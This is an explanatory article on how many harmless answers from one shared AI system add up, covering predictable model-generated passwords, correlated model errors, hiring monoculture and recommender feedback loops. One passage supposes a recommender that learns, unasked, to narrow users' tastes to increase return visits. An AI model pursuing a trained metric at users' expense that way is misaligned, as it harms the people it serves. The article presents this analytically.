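# Aggregate Effects of Individually Harmless Requests to One AI System

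## What does it mean for harmless requests to add up?

An aggregate effect of an AI system is a result of its combined answers that nobody can see in any single answer. A chatbot, a search engine or a recommender system (software that picks what a person sees next) may answer millions of people a day. Reviewers mostly check such systems one answer at a time, so they can miss these effects. For example, traffic may move onto a side street, a population may read a narrower range of books, or two answers that are harmless separately may together reveal someone's salary.

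An experiment with passwords illustrates the idea. In *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), researchers at the security company Irregular sent Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a fresh conversation so that no answer could influence another. Most of the passwords were about sixteen characters long and mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and symbols. Only 30 of the 50 were distinct. One string, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times, and many of the others were similar to it.

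A person who received that string had no reason to distrust it. When Irregular ran one of Claude's passwords through several strength meters, including the one in the password manager KeePass, they rated it excellent, and one estimated that cracking it would take centuries. The rating was fair for the string alone, since a perfectly random generator would produce `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` as often as any other sequence of sixteen characters. The password is weak because of how often the model produces it, and a person can't tell that from one answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) classes such faults as miscalibration, a mismatch between the probabilities a model works with and the real ones. The paper cites tests in which a model is told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, repeats the figure correctly, and then simulates the coin at different odds.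 Asking the model about randomness would therefore not expose the problem either.

Irregular measured the weakness in bits of entropy, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The entropy of a character is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible value. A fair draw from 70 characters (the letters in both cases, ten digits and eight symbols) gives log₂ 70, or about 6.13 bits, and sixteen fair draws give about 98. More than half of Claude's passwords began with a capital G, which reduces the first position to 2.08 bits, and all sixteen positions together had about 27. An ordinary computer can try that many possibilities in seconds if the attacker has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and can guess without limit. Irregular also tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model whose interface shows the most likely next characters and their probabilities. It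 calculated about 20 bits, or roughly a million guesses, for a password that would have more than 120 bits if it were random.

The entropy of Claude's passwords is probably even lower than 27 bits, because adding up the entropy of each position separately ignores how strongly each character depends on the ones before it. An attacker who tried the most common password first would have broken into 18 of the 50 accounts with a single guess each, even if the login page blocked accounts after five wrong attempts.

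### Whether newer models still do it

GitGuardian's *the bot fingerprint detecting llm passwords* repeated the test on a larger scale, with 40 models and 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Opus 4.6's passwords were unique. The GPT-5 models never repeated a whole password, but the six characters `vQ7!mZ` appeared in 6% of GPT-5.2's, billions of times more often than expected by chance. Most of Irregular's Opus passwords began with a capital letter, while all of GitGuardian's began with a lowercase one. The most common string seems to depend on the model's settings and how it is accessed, but both tests found passwords concentrated around particular strings.

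Nobody seems to have published a password test of the models released later in 2026, so the evidence on those comes from similar tasks. On 1 September, Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six systems 200 times each for six random numbers between 1 and 49. There are nearly 14 million possible tickets, so the chance of even one repeat in 200 fair draws is about one in 703. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna returned only eight different tickets. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same ticket in 26% of its answers, and Perplexity's search-based system did so in 68%. Żatuchin could not rule out that some providers store a reply and resend it when they receive the same prompt. That would change the explanation, but users would still be getting the same ticket as each other.

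The habit probably comes from training. A base model learns only to continue text, and instruction tuning then trains it to give helpful replies. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), number choices became less uniform after instruction tuning in all 15 pairs of models that allowed the comparison. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that answered 7 in 97% of 200 requests for a random number from 1 to 10. When the range went up to 100, it chose 42 most often, and when the researchers forbade 42, it chose 37 about half the time. Vesselin Bontchev, a reader of Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), commented that predictable passwords are to be expected from programs designed to generate statistically likely words.

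Models differ a good deal in how evenly they choose between equivalent options. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored such random choices from 0, always the same pick, to 1, an even spread. On the English text tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more varied, does not fix this. At the highest value Anthropic allows, Irregular still got the favourite password twice in ten tries. Having the model call an ordinary random-number program does work, and Opus 4.6 usually did so when it ran inside Anthropic's coding tool. But when Irregular changed "generate" to "suggest" in the request, the model went back to making up passwords itself.

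The concentration of answers has been demonstrated, but it seems to have caused little harm so far. GitGuardian checked 34 million passwords that had leaked on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, between November 2025 and March 2026. It classified about 28,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, as generated by language models, and concluded that the problem was not widespread. (The same patterns can also identify which model produced a password, with moderate reliability.) Neither company reports a break-in.

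### The terms

An *individually harmless request* is one that a careful reviewer would approve if they saw only that request and its answer. The user can still be harmed by the answer, as the person with the much-repeated password was, even though the reviewer had no reason to object. A *shared system* is one model, ranking or piece of software that answers many users. Because the answers have a common source, they can be skewed in the same direction even though the users never meet and their conversations are separate.

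An aggregate effect can be good or bad. If millions of people ask whether they can mix bleach with ammonia, they should all get the same answer, and the aggregate effect is a population that knows not to do it. Giving everyone the same answer does harm when the answer's value depends on other people having a different one, or when the answer is slightly wrong.

### Three forms

In the simplest case, a slight bias in an assistant's answers adds up across many requests. Suppose a million people ask the same assistant what to cook tonight. 20% would have made chicken without asking, and the assistant suggests it to 22%. If they all follow the advice, they cook 20,000 more chicken dinners that evening. Nobody can identify the extra dinners, because chicken is a reasonable suggestion in every case and most of the people who got it would have cooked it anyway. The bias is visible only in totals,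 such as a poultry wholesaler's sales, and the number of extra dinners grows with the number of people who ask.

An answer can also be excellent advice for one person but lose its value as others receive it, because they are competing for something scarce. In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) asked nine models from three companies, all current in November 2026, to name projects from short briefs. All nine suggested "Ledgerly" for freelancers' invoicing software, and "Spikewatch" appeared in 31 of 45 runs for a tool that watches log files. A name is useful because it distinguishes one product from another, and the number of GitHub projects called Ledgerly rose from 10 to 803. That increase does not prove that models supplied the names, but Schipper spoke to two developers whose games had the same name as Schipper's own game, Glyphfall, and both had got it from an AI. Passwords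 have the same problem, because they are useful only if nobody else can guess them.

Finally, as few as two answers can together disclose a fact that neither contains. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant for the average salary in a team of eight and is told 52,000. One member leaves, and a month later another employee asks the same question and is told that the remaining seven earn 51,000 on average. The team's total pay has fallen from 416,000 to 357,000, so the departed colleague earned 59,000, provided nobody else's pay has changed. Both answers were accurate and unbiased. Making the assistant's replies more varied would help with names and passwords, but in the salary case it would help only if the replies also became less accurate.

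### Who wants the result

Anthropic did not want the model to have a favourite password, and users did not ask for one. It was a by-product of training the model to produce plausible text. The same pattern of answers could have come about in other ways.

The operator, the company that runs the system, may intend the combined effect. For example, a shop could set its assistant to recommend the house brand slightly more often than the brand's merits justify. Each recommendation would be for a decent product, and only the operator would have both a motive to skew the recommendations and the sales figures to see their total effect.

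A single party may be seeking the combined result. Someone who wanted to learn the departed colleague's salary could have asked both questions, a month apart and from different accounts, and to the assistant this would look like two curious employees. The requests are dangerous because of the plan that connects them, which neither request reveals.

Or the system itself may have learned to bring the result about. For example, developers might train a recommender to maximise return visits. If people with narrower tastes return more often, training could favour recommendations that narrow tastes, even if no developer specified or even considered that aim. Evidence that tastes have narrowed isn't enough to show that this has happened, because a system that merely followed people's changing tastes would leave much the same record.

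A reviewer cannot tell these cases apart by reading individual answers, and may not be able to even by reading all of them. Yet the case determines the right response, which may be to repair a defect, regulate an operator, catch an attacker, or change what the training rewards. Intent can also shift while the answers stay the same. Irregular published its findings in February 2026 and urged AI companies to train their models to use proper random generators. A company that read this and left its model unchanged would still not want weak passwords, but it could no longer say they were unexpected.

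### Feedback loops and externalities

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change behaviour and the changed behaviour becomes its next input. Developers who accept the name Ledgerly publish projects under it, and if those projects end up in the next model's training data, that model will be even more likely to suggest the name. No one has shown that this happened with Ledgerly. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates a shorter version of the cycle, in which an assistant looks up documents before it answers, as many do, and those documents come to include the model's own earlier answers. The paper reports that responses then collapse, which for questions about products or organisations means that every response in a round names the same ones. It separately counts the questions on which responses already agreed in the first round, which is sensible because the loop did not cause that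 agreement. Irregular's 50 conversations did not include a feedback loop.

Feedback loops can also dampen an effect. If a route planner detects that a road is filling up and sends the next drivers elsewhere, it counteracts the crowding its earlier answers caused.

An externality is a harm or benefit to someone who had no part in the choice that caused it. A freelancer who names a product Ledgerly at the system's suggestion is pleased with the answer and might rate it highly. Some of the harm falls on people who already used the name and whose customers now find someone else. The freelancer's rating and a reviewer's assessment of the conversation both omit this harm because those people weren't in the conversation. An operator who uses such ratings to improve the system could make every user happier with their own answer and still leave users as a group worse off.

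### An older idea

Economists described collective outcomes that nobody chose long before chatbots existed. Alfred Kahn called the problem "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay, prompted by the end of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York. Each traveller who drove or flew made a sensible choice about one trip, but none of them ever had to decide whether the town should have a railway. Kahn argues, in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), that a hundred customers' separate choices may together cause an outcome they would have voted against. Thomas Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) collects many similar cases. The best known is a model in which households would be content on a mixed street and move only when too few of their neighbours resemble them, yet end up in almost separate districts.

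Kahn's travellers and Schelling's households each made up their own minds. When fifty people ask Claude for a password, the same model makes the choice all fifty times, so their passwords can match without any contact between them. Anthropic could remedy this by changing how its model makes passwords, which would change everyone's next one, whereas nobody could have changed how all of Ithaca's travellers chose.

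## How can separate answers line up without any communication?

Answers from a shared system don't have to match as closely as Claude's passwords did to add up. It is enough for them to be slightly off in the same direction. The general argument is:

1. Many people put similar questions to one shared system.
2. The errors in its answers tend to go in the same direction.
3. In an average of many answers, errors that differ from person to person largely cancel out, while errors that everyone shares remain.
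4. Enough people act on the answers.
5. The shared error is small compared with the normal variation between acceptable answers, so a reviewer who reads one answer does not notice it.

A population can shift in a direction that nobody asked for and that can't be detected from any single answer. The average shift does not shrink as more people use the system.

Statement 3 is mathematical, but the other four are empirical, and each is false for some systems. For example, people may ignore the advice, or a system may lean one way for half its users and the other way for the rest. *Correlated answers* are answers to different users that lean or err in the same direction because they have a common source.

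### What averaging removes

Suppose *n* people each ask an assistant for a fair price for a used bicycle. Each answer's error is zero on average and has standard deviation *s*, which is roughly the size of a typical error. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if one error gives no information about the other and 1 if the errors are identical.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a contribution from every pair. There are *n* variances of *s*² each, and *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs that contribute *rs*² each. An average is the sum divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*²:

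Variance of the average = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*]

As *n* grows, the 1/*n* term approaches zero and the variance approaches *rs*². *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the same result for answers that are either right or wrong.

Suppose a typical error is $10 and 10,000 people ask. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is 100/10,000, or 0.01, so the average price is off by about 10 cents. If *r* is 0.25, the variance is about 25 and the average is off by about $5. With a million people, the average would be off by about one cent if the errors were independent, but still by about $5 if they were correlated.

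A correlation of 0.25 means that each error has a common part of about $5 and a private part of about $8.70 (the variances, 25 and 75, add up to 100). A reviewer who saw one bicycle priced $5 too high would have no reason to object, since single answers are often off by twice that. But if 10,000 buyers each paid $5 too much, sellers would receive an extra $50,000. The common part is a fixed number for one model and one question, and $5 is its typical size over many questions. The same model might have no common error on bicycle prices but a large one on piano prices.

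The average of *n* answers with correlation *r* is only as good as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers, a number that never exceeds 1/*r*. The average of the 10,000 bicycle prices is about as good as the average of four independent ones. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1 is equivalent to about ten independent voters. The idea predates language models. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

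### Copying and a common source

Crowds can also come to agree through herding, in which people copy others they can observe. Suppose visitors to a town arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants, and each visitor's hunch about which is better is right two times out of three. If the first two both choose the restaurant on the left, a third visitor who favours the other has good reason to follow them, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone who comes later is in the same position, so the whole crowd goes left on the judgement of two people, who are both wrong one time in nine.

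Herding builds up over time and depends on who arrives first and what later arrivals can see. If the restaurants had no windows, the visitors would go back to following their own hunches. A common source can align their choices without these conditions. If all the visitors ask the same assistant at the same moment from separate hotel rooms, and it recommends the restaurant on the left to each of them, their choices line up from the start, whether or not they can see other diners.

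A researcher can therefore tell the two apart by preventing people from observing one another. Irregular's separate conversations ruled out copying in the same way. In ordinary life the two often operate together. For example, an assistant may send enough people to a restaurant to fill it, and passers-by may then follow the crowd.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same algorithm or model by many decision-makers, such as employers or banks. The opposite, in which each uses its own, is often called polyculture. The terms come from agriculture, where one disease can wipe out a region planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal conditions, without a shock comparable to a crop disease, and even if it is more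 accurate than what it replaces.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a ranking from an outside vendor. The vendor's ranking is more accurate than a firm's own, but both firms would get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Mistakes in the rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. A larger factor means a more accurate ranking. If the factor is 2 for each firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the vendor's, each firm's ranking puts the best candidate on top 57% of the time, and the vendor's does so 60% of the time.

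If both firms rank for themselves, the one that hires first gets a candidate worth 1.429 on average and the other gets 1.054. If both use the vendor, the first gets 1.478 but the second gets only 1.000. The second firm has to take the runner-up from the list that its rival has just used. Its own ranking would have been a fresh look at the two remaining candidates, with a chance of catching the vendor's mistake. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so its expected result is as follows:

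| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm does better with the vendor whatever its rival does. Both therefore use it, and both end up with 1.239 when they could have had 1.241. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

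The loss here is tiny, and it disappears if the vendor is slightly more accurate. At an accuracy of 2.25, each firm gets 1.244 when both use the vendor, which is more than they get separately. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the Mallows model always has a range of accuracies that produces a loss, but the losses in their examples are mostly small too. In one case with three firms, each gets 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. With another kind of random error, the loss was about 4%. They could construct much worse cases by allowing bad hires to cost a firm money, so that the total goes from positive to negative.

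The paradox also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, which fills each place on the list by a new random draw from the remaining candidates, the runner-up is on average as good as the top candidate in a new ranking of those remaining, so sharing a ranking does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in hiring markets where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in those markets. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that results can improve greatly when firms use a shared ranking strategically instead of simply following it down the list.

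The gap can be much larger with many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market in which each applicant's score is their true value plus random noise. If firms score applicants separately, an applicant gets a job when their highest score exceeds the hiring cutoff. With enough firms, the highest score tracks true value closely, so almost all the jobs go to the best applicants even though each firm's judgement is poor. This holds only if extreme errors are rare, because otherwise the highest score mostly reflects luck. If the firms share one score, an able applicant whose score falls below the cutoff by chance is rejected by every firm.

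In this model, shared scoring benefits the applicants who get jobs. Anyone who meets one firm's standard meets every firm's, so they can choose the firm they like best. Peng and Garg also found that separate scoring gives a bigger advantage to people who can submit many applications.

### Does sharing shut more people out?

The best-known objection to monoculture, developed by Kathleen Creel of Northeastern University and several co-authors, is about *systemic exclusion*, in which every decision-maker turns the same person away. A job applicant whom one algorithm misjudges has another chance with an employer that uses a different algorithm, but gets the same result if every employer uses the same one.

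There is some evidence that separate answers line up without communication. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an audit of commercial text, image and speech systems from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one system improved, the gains went mostly to people whom the other systems already served well.

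In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers, all of which used the hiring company pymetrics. Applicants play a set of online games, and a separate model for each position uses their results to recommend them or not. Pymetrics reuses the results for 330 days, so models that weigh them similarly will keep making the same recommendation about the same person.

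Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, this would have happened to about one person in 6,000. The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Each applicant passed at least 52 of them. But when the simulation limited people to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

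Some of this would occur without a shared vendor, because a weak applicant will do badly with independent judges too. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there were close to what independent decisions would produce. However, that experiment used applications designed to be equally appealing, so few were weak enough for every company to turn down. The comparison supports the view that sharing a vendor matters, but it can't show how much of the excess comes from sharing one.

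Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object to counting rejections because most applicants care about whether they get a job, and the number of jobs does not depend on how employers choose. If there are 100 candidates and 90 firms with one job each, ten people will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the firms do share one, the second firm to hire takes the runner-up because the first has already hired the top candidate.

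They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. A shared algorithm can rank the candidates in six ways, and candidate C goes without a job in two of them. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings, and C goes without a job in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, C's risk is one in three either way. Separate algorithms can also leave out someone whom both firms rank second, if each firm has a different favourite. Sharing seems to exclude more people only if each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, and in that case there would be more jobs with separate algorithms.

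In the simulated job market in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), far more applicants got no interview when every firm used the same language model than when firms used different ones. The measure did not account for how many people each firm could hire or how many jobs each applicant could accept.

Creel gives weight to whether a human ever considers the application. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can provide practice or encouragement, but think being considered usually does little for someone who doesn't get the job. They also doubt that monoculture leaves the same people out year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B still has no job. If they had shared one ranking, reversing it would have given the first job to the person left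 out the year before.

This is a good reply about jobs, and Peng and Garg had already made the same point about numbers. The pymetrics study shows that one vendor's models repeatedly reject the same people, but not that more people are out of work as a result. Which people go without a job can still change, and in Peng and Garg's model, employers that share a score hire fewer of the able applicants.

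The reply also works only where there is a fixed number of places. Hedden and Raghavan give film awards as an exception, because every jury can choose the same actor. Speech recognition is a more serious exception. If every voice assistant fails to understand a particular accent, its speakers lose out and nobody else gains. Many requests to chatbots are similar, since giving one person a correct answer does not usually prevent someone else from getting one.

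### What a single system fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan find two other objections more convincing. One is that a shared system loses the "wisdom of crowds" that Peng and Garg describe, in which many independent judgements together identify the best candidates. The other is that a shared system may explore too little.

Suppose customers choose between two products and always buy the one with the better record so far. If the better product has bad luck early on, everyone abandons it and its record never recovers. One unlucky run is enough to cause this when all customers share one record. If separate groups keep separate records, some group will probably stick with the better product, and an observer who later pools the records can find out that it is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely than separate records to leave the better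 product unidentified.

Hiring forces some exploration because firms cannot all employ the same top candidate. Separate algorithms still did better than a single ordinary one in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of repeated hiring. The problem may be milder in practice, since platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately try options that do not look best, and people who have unusual tastes or like taking risks explore on their own.

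Their proposed remedy is an *ensemble*, an algorithm that combines the outputs of many others, for example by averaging their scores. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which each firm had its own noisy estimate of every candidate. The ensemble produced the best hires, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. The ensemble uses all the firms' information in every decision, while a firm deciding separately uses only part of it.

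Building an ensemble may not be practical. Hedden and Raghavan point out that an ensemble of hiring managers would need every manager's judgment of every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. An ensemble also gives everyone the same answer. It can make a shared estimate of a bicycle's price more accurate, but if its models agreed on the best name for an invoicing product, every freelancer who asked would get that name.

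### Whether several models are really several

Combining the answers of several models follows the same formula as averaging the answers of many users, so the benefit depends on how independent the models are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models could be equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent ones.

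All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. People are not independent either, but Kohli's equivalent figure for the human annotators was 5.79. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these numbers may not hold for current models.

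*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.96, between the errors that Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made in predictions about stocks. Although the models came from three companies, together they were worth 1.03 independent voters, hardly better than one model alone. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

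Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such measurements depend heavily on the researcher's choices. To say that models agree too much, a researcher needs a *null model*, a description of how much they would agree if they were independent. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If they are independent, they should both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others, they should agree on 76% even if their errors are independent.

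Jo and colleagues reanalysed two large sets of test results, one from 72 language models and the other from 451. Earlier methods had shown strong excess agreement in both. When the researchers allowed for differences in question difficulty, most of that excess disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

That does not prove the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the analysis attributes the shared failure to their difficulty. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement until they added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any pattern of agreement.

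They recommend that researchers justify their choice of null model, models and questions, repeat the analysis with reasonable alternatives, and investigate any differences. In the larger set of results, they found clusters of models that seemed to reflect who had built the models more than what the models were good at, and concluded that some monoculture was present. Kohli's result is less exposed to circularity, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer. Difficulty in that sense explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions. But a question could still be hard for models and not for people.

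The reason answers are correlated does not change the size of the aggregate effect. The average of 10,000 answers is equally far off whether the question would mislead any model or one company's training data caused the error. The reason does matter for deciding what to do, because spreading users across ten models helps only if the models would make different mistakes.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that developers can produce such models from a single set of training data when an error comes from random choices during training, since repeating the training with new random choices can then give a different result. This does not work when the data itself is the problem. If a group makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then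 fail the same people. With a sample of 5,000, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%.

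## What have recommender systems done to the people who use them?

A recommender system learns what people like from what they click. But people can only click on what they see, and the system chooses much of that, so its training data is partly a record of its own earlier suggestions. On a music service, the feedback loop works like this:

1. The service shows each listener a list of songs, with the ones it predicts they will like best at the top.
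2. Listeners mostly play songs near the top, because few people scroll through a whole list.
3. The service records what they played.
4. It retrains the recommender on that record, which often does not distinguish a song someone played because it was at the top from a song they would have looked for anyway.
5. Songs with more plays move up, and the cycle starts again.

Many recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which finds people whose histories are similar to the user's and suggests what they played or bought. The panel headed "Customers who bought this item also bought" in an online shop is an example. A collaborative filter has no data for recommending a song that nobody has played, however good it is.

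### Two equally good songs

Suppose songs A and B are equally good, and by chance A has three plays and B has two. A service picks one of the songs for each new listener, who plays it. If the service picks at random, A's share of plays will be close to 50% after another 1,000 plays, despite its early lead.

Now suppose the service shows each song in proportion to its plays so far. The next listener gets A with a probability of 60%. If they get A, it leads by 4 to 2 and its probability rises to 67%. Otherwise the songs are level at 3 to 3. A's average share after this listener is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6, which is still 60%, and the same calculation works for every later listener. One lucky play at the start therefore raises A's share by ten percentage points on average, no matter how many people use the service.

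Individual outcomes vary a lot around that average. In the long run, A ends up ahead in about 69% of cases, and in nearly a third of cases one song gets more than three times as many plays as the other. The shares settle as plays accumulate, so someone looking at the figures later would see what seems to be a stable preference. A service that always showed the song with more plays would give A all of the next 1,000, for a total of 1,003 to 2.

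The musicians who made song B have something to complain about, but the listeners don't, because each of them heard a song that was just as good.

### Eight histories of the same music chart

A real music chart has only one history, so researchers studying it cannot tell whether a hit would become a hit again if the market started over. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got around this by running several copies of the same market at once. For the experiment, usually known as MusicLab, they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked.

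A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where participants also saw how many people in their own world had already downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, for 69 and then 83 days, with about 700 people per world in each run. In the first run, songs appeared in random positions. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded, like a simple recommender that gives everyone the same list.

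They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads and close to 1 if a few songs get nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, which could not see other people's choices. The worlds were also less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Inequality and unpredictability were both higher in the second experiment.

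Quality still affected how well songs did. The researchers measured it by a song's popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, though almost any other result was possible. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) summarises MusicLab as showing that quality predicted popularity poorly, which is a stronger claim than the original finding that better songs did better on average.

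Because song positions were random in the first experiment, its results must come from people responding to the download counts. In the second, popular songs had high counts and were also at the top of the page, so some people may have clicked on them just because they came first. The participants also differed (36% were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second), which makes the comparison between the experiments less reliable than the comparisons within each.

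The difference between counts and positions matters because most recommenders do not need to show counts. People who can't see what others chose can't copy them directly, but a ranking built from other people's clicks still passes those choices on, so it combines herding with the influence of a common source.

### What retraining adds

Everyone in a MusicLab world saw the same songs and counts. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates what happens when each person gets their own list. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at each step. Users had fixed tastes and chose one item per step, based on how much they expected to enjoy it and how high it was on their list. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as attractive as the top item to be chosen.

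The researchers measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two people each play ten songs and have five in common, they have played 15 different songs between them, and the score is 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is good, since people with similar tastes should often like the same things, so the researchers compared each recommender with an ideal one that had perfect information about what every user would enjoy.

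Recommenders trained only once made users slightly more alike than the ideal recommender would have, but the difference soon faded. When the recommenders were retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing, without a matching increase in how much users enjoyed their choices. This happened with every realistic design tested, but not with a recommender that made random suggestions. Users who enjoyed their choices less than others did also tended to have become more like their closest match.

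The simulated users' behaviour converged even though their tastes never changed. The same could be true of real users whose histories grow more alike. The simulation can't show how often this happens on real services, but it does suggest a possible cause that an operator can correct, which is retraining on data the recommender has already influenced. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to account for that influence, which made users' behaviour less alike and left them better off.

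### More variety for each shopper, less for the shop

A large North American retailer tested recommendations on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed the results for 1.14 million visitors and about 82,000 products. Most visitors saw no recommendations. About 125,000 randomly chosen visitors saw a panel of products that similar customers had viewed, and another 137,000 saw a panel of products that similar customers had bought.

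Both panels made total sales more concentrated. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling type of product accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% without recommendations, and the top five accounted for 14.5% instead of 10.0%. But customers also combined types of product that they had rarely bought together before. The best-selling type shared at least one customer with 61 other types, up from 43.

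Five film fans show how both can happen. Each likes a different genre and buys two films:

| | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Western fan | 2 westerns | 1 western, 1 comedy |
| Horror fan | 2 horror films | 1 horror film, 1 comedy |
| War film fan | 2 war films | 1 war film, 1 comedy |
| Musical fan | 2 musicals | 1 musical, 1 comedy |
| Comedy fan | 2 comedies | 2 comedies |
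| Comedy's share of sales | 20% | 60% |

Four of the five now watch twice as many genres, and could truthfully say that the recommender broadened their tastes. Yet sales, which were perfectly even, now have a Gini coefficient of 0.4, because all four added the same genre. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) predicted this combination from a theoretical model several years before the retailer's experiment.

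The real shop's film sales followed this pattern, with more variety for individuals and less overall. Across all its products, total sales clearly became more concentrated, but the change in individual variety was unclear. Most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks, so the data contained little information about individual variety.

The real shop also differed from the example in that the recommendations increased sales. Buyers who saw the purchase-based panel bought 2.56 items on average, compared with 2.44 for those who didn't. Less popular products therefore sold more than before, even though their share of sales fell. A small manufacturer might welcome the recommender despite losing market share to larger competitors.

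A feedback loop probably contributed little to these results. The retailer retrained its recommenders every three days, but on data from the whole site, where about three-quarters of visitors saw no recommendations. Giving similar customers similar suggestions was enough to concentrate sales. If the retailer had shown the panels to everyone for a year, a feedback loop could have added to the effect, but the experiment can't show by how much.

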